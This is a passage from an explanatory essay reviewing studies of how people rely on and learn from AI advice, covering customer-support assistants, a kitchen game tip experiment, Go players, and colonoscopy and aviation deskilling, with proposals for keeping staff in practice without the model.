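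A small 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey provides better evidence. They taught 24 engineering students to run a simulated plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Half saw the aid fail during training, and the rest were only told that it could. Those who saw it fail checked its diagnoses more carefully, though still not as fully as they should have. An academy could run a similar test by giving a random half of its cadets practice with a model that makes realistic mistakes. To detect a difference as large as the one between cadets and the public, it would need about 190 rounds of bad advice in each group.

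### Learning from a model

Klein wanted hospitals to teach physicians the 20 or so variables that a cardiac program relied on. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, tested a similar idea by extracting one piece of advice from a learned model and giving it to people playing a computer game.

The player runs a kitchen in which a chef, a sous-chef and a server must chop, cook and plate four burgers in as few time steps as possible. The chef cooks quickly and plates slowly, and the server does the opposite. If the server is free and only cooking needs doing, the player must either have the server cook slowly or leave the server idle. In the harder version, the chef leaves after two rounds, and the player has four more rounds to adapt.

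The researchers first recorded 172 people playing the harder version without help. A program then learned the value of each possible move, written Q*(s, a). This is the best result still available to a player who takes action a in situation s and plays perfectly from then on. The researchers listed simple rules of the form "if the situation is like this, do that" and gave each one a score:

score = average over recorded games of Σ Q*(s, a′)

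The sum runs over every decision in a game. Where the rule applies, a′ is the action it recommends, and everywhere else it is what the player did. Suppose the player leaves the server idle at a point where the game could then finish in 40 steps at best, but could finish in 37 if the server cooked. A rule that makes this change adds three points to the score. A rule that replaces a harmless action adds nothing, however often it applies. The score ignores that people who follow a tip will meet different situations later, but the researchers saw little such change in practice.

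They then randomly divided 1,011 new players into four groups. One got no tip. Another got the program's tip, "Server should cook twice". A third got the tip that experienced players most often recommended, "Server should cook once". The fourth got "Sous-chef should plate twice", which was based on the most common differences between people's moves and perfect play, regardless of whether they mattered.

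Players given the program's tip averaged 37.1 steps in the last round, where perfect play takes 34. Nineteen per cent of them played perfectly, compared with under 1% in every other group. People without a tip took four rounds to play as well as this group did in its first. People given the tip about plating did worse than people given no tip. The experienced players had noticed that the server should cook more, but not how much more.

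Many players disliked the program's tip at first, because they had just learned to keep the server away from the stove. The share who followed it more than doubled over the four rounds. They also became more likely to have the server chop once, a part of perfect play that nobody had told them about. But the tip stayed on the screen and the kitchen never changed after the chef left, so the experiment doesn't show whether players would remember the lesson or could use it in a different kitchen. The method also relied on a game simple enough for a computer to find perfect play. Where a computer can't do that, Bastani and colleagues suggest learning from the records of the best workers.

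*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a business software company as it gradually introduced a language model that suggested replies. Agents could edit or ignore the suggestions. Those with the tool resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the less skilled and less experienced resolved 30% more. Agents who had the tool and two months' experience did as well as agents who had more than six months' experience but no tool. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little.

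Brynjolfsson and colleagues used outages of the tool to see what agents had learned. During outages, agents still did better than they had before the tool arrived, especially those who had followed its suggestions most closely. The tool may not explain all of this improvement, because agents also improve with ordinary experience, and keen agents may both follow advice and learn quickly. But there was no sign that a few months of suggestions had left agents unable to work without them.

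The best agents followed the suggestions more and more, even though doing so slightly worsened their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry about the effect on later versions of the model if the best agents contribute fewer ideas of their own. Klein's "smuggled expertise" raises the same concern, because a model that learned from skilled staff depends on some staff staying skilled.

A randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba also found that weaker staff gained most. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and drafted a solution at the start of each chat. Agents still replied faster later in the chat, when the assistant was no longer active. This may only be because a good start makes the rest of a chat easier, so it is weaker evidence of learning than the outages.

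With the assistant, customers' ratings of the top fifth of Alibaba's agents fell, and more customers came back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted routines that had been working well. Agents handle several chats at once, and the top agents who used it spent more time away from each customer. Blind trust probably wasn't the cause, because the top agents used the assistant less than others and were more sceptical of it.

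Some longer-term evidence comes from professional Go players, who study with programs much stronger than they are, then compete without them. In 2023, Shin and colleagues used a program to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals had played since 1950. The quality of their moves barely changed for decades, then rose after strong programs appeared. The study had no comparison group, and the grading program may favour the style that players learned from similar programs. Still, these players have kept choosing their own moves, which may be why the programs have improved their play instead of replacing it.

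### When the model is switched off

Skill fade is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. The best-known evidence that AI causes it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

In late 2021, four Polish centres began using software that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies, on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after.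 The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggested that the extra workload might have lowered detection. The researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination.

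Other figures from the study also raise doubts. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they found before they had it. Heavier workloads or different patients would lower detection rates both with and without the software after its introduction, and so would skill fade if the software made up for only part of what the doctors had lost. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as often as before. The fall was largest in the centres that had started with the highest rates, where some decline was likely anyway.

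*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in Norway with a stronger design. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of examinations that found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors' previous colonoscopies | Before | With AI | After |
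|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear gain or loss in either group once the software was removed. But their results for experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so they don't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one found in Poland.

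Both results could also be right. The Polish doctors were using the software on other days, so they may have grown used to waiting for its marks, a habit that could fade if the software were removed permanently. The Norwegian study also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, which are probably the easiest to miss. Pedersen and colleagues mention a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline over three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on that study, called this "a reassuring signal", although the doctors may also have improved through experience in that time.

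In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who no longer search every frame for growths may use that attention better elsewhere. The danger comes when a hospital fails to preserve the skills it will need if the software breaks down or gives misleading results. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they meant their work to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs rigorous trials.

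Aviation research suggests that pilots' judgement fades faster than their handling of the aircraft. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely did so. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures. In 1998, Arthur and colleagues pooled studies of skill loss and found a similar pattern. Mental tasks suffered more than physical ones, and after more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations.

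Choosing a tactic is a mental task, so these findings are a warning to controllers and military planners, but there seems to be no comparable study of planners who worked with a planning tool for months and then lost it.

### Keeping in practice

Staff can judge a model's tactics only if they keep choosing tactics without it, but they lose the model's help on every case they handle alone. In the thousand invented cases, the model alone got 850 right, and staff raised the total to 890 by making 80 overrides, 60 of them right. If their skill faded until only 40 of the 80 were right, the total would fall back to 850. Suppose staff handled 50 of the thousand cases alone to stay in practice, and got 80% of those right. If this preserved their skill, the total would be about 885, five fewer than with full skill and no practice cases, but 35 more than if the skill had faded.

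As the model improves, letting staff handle cases alone causes more mistakes that the model would have avoided, and staff find fewer model errors to correct. The main reason to keep their skill is then so they can take over when the model fails. Practicing on a simulator avoids the extra mistakes in real cases, but it takes staff away from live work.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and separate checks of how well doctors perform with and without it. In 2013 the FAA similarly encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. These proposals are sensible, but nobody has shown how much unaided practice is enough. If the Polish effect is real and fades soon after the software is removed, occasional periods without the software might be enough.

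Researchers have tested some other remedies, mostly on people who were not trained staff. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that people relied less on wrong advice when the system made them think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. People least liked the designs that worked best. The experiment measured reliance during the task, so it doesn't show that answering first preserves skill over months. Answering first does ensure that people keep making the choice themselves.

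A trial in a Turkish high school, published in 2025 by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, comes closest to testing both skill fade and a remedy for it. Nearly a thousand students practised mathematics with or without a chatbot. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without one, but 17% worse in an exam taken without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints that teachers had prepared, without giving away the answer, did better still in practice, and most of the harm in the exam disappeared. The students were learning new material, while a controller would be trying to keep an old skill, but the trial shows that the design of the tool can matter as much as whether people have one.

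An employer could build the same idea into a model that recommends tactics. In some cases the model could give only a warning, such as "check the climb rate of the lower aircraft", and show its preferred tactic after the controller had chosen. That would keep staff practising and give them prompt feedback. When the model's tactic wasn't better, the feedback would teach staff its mistakes, so an instructor would need to review a sample of the cases where the model and the controller chose different tactics.

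A health service could test whether any of this works by randomly assigning some doctors to regular sessions without the software and letting others use it all the time. After several months, both groups would do a set of examinations unaided. The trial would need about 820 examinations in each group to detect a difference the size of the Polish fall, and more to allow for differences between doctors. Controllers would be easier to test, because an air traffic service could give everyone the same simulated conflicts, turning the model off in some conflicts and planting mistakes in its output in others.

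The trial should also vary how much controllers practice without the model. If those who worked one shift a month without it scored as well as those who worked four, the service would not need to withhold the model for the other three. If both groups got worse, the service would need to find out whether more practice could prevent the decline, or accept that its staff could no longer take over from the model.
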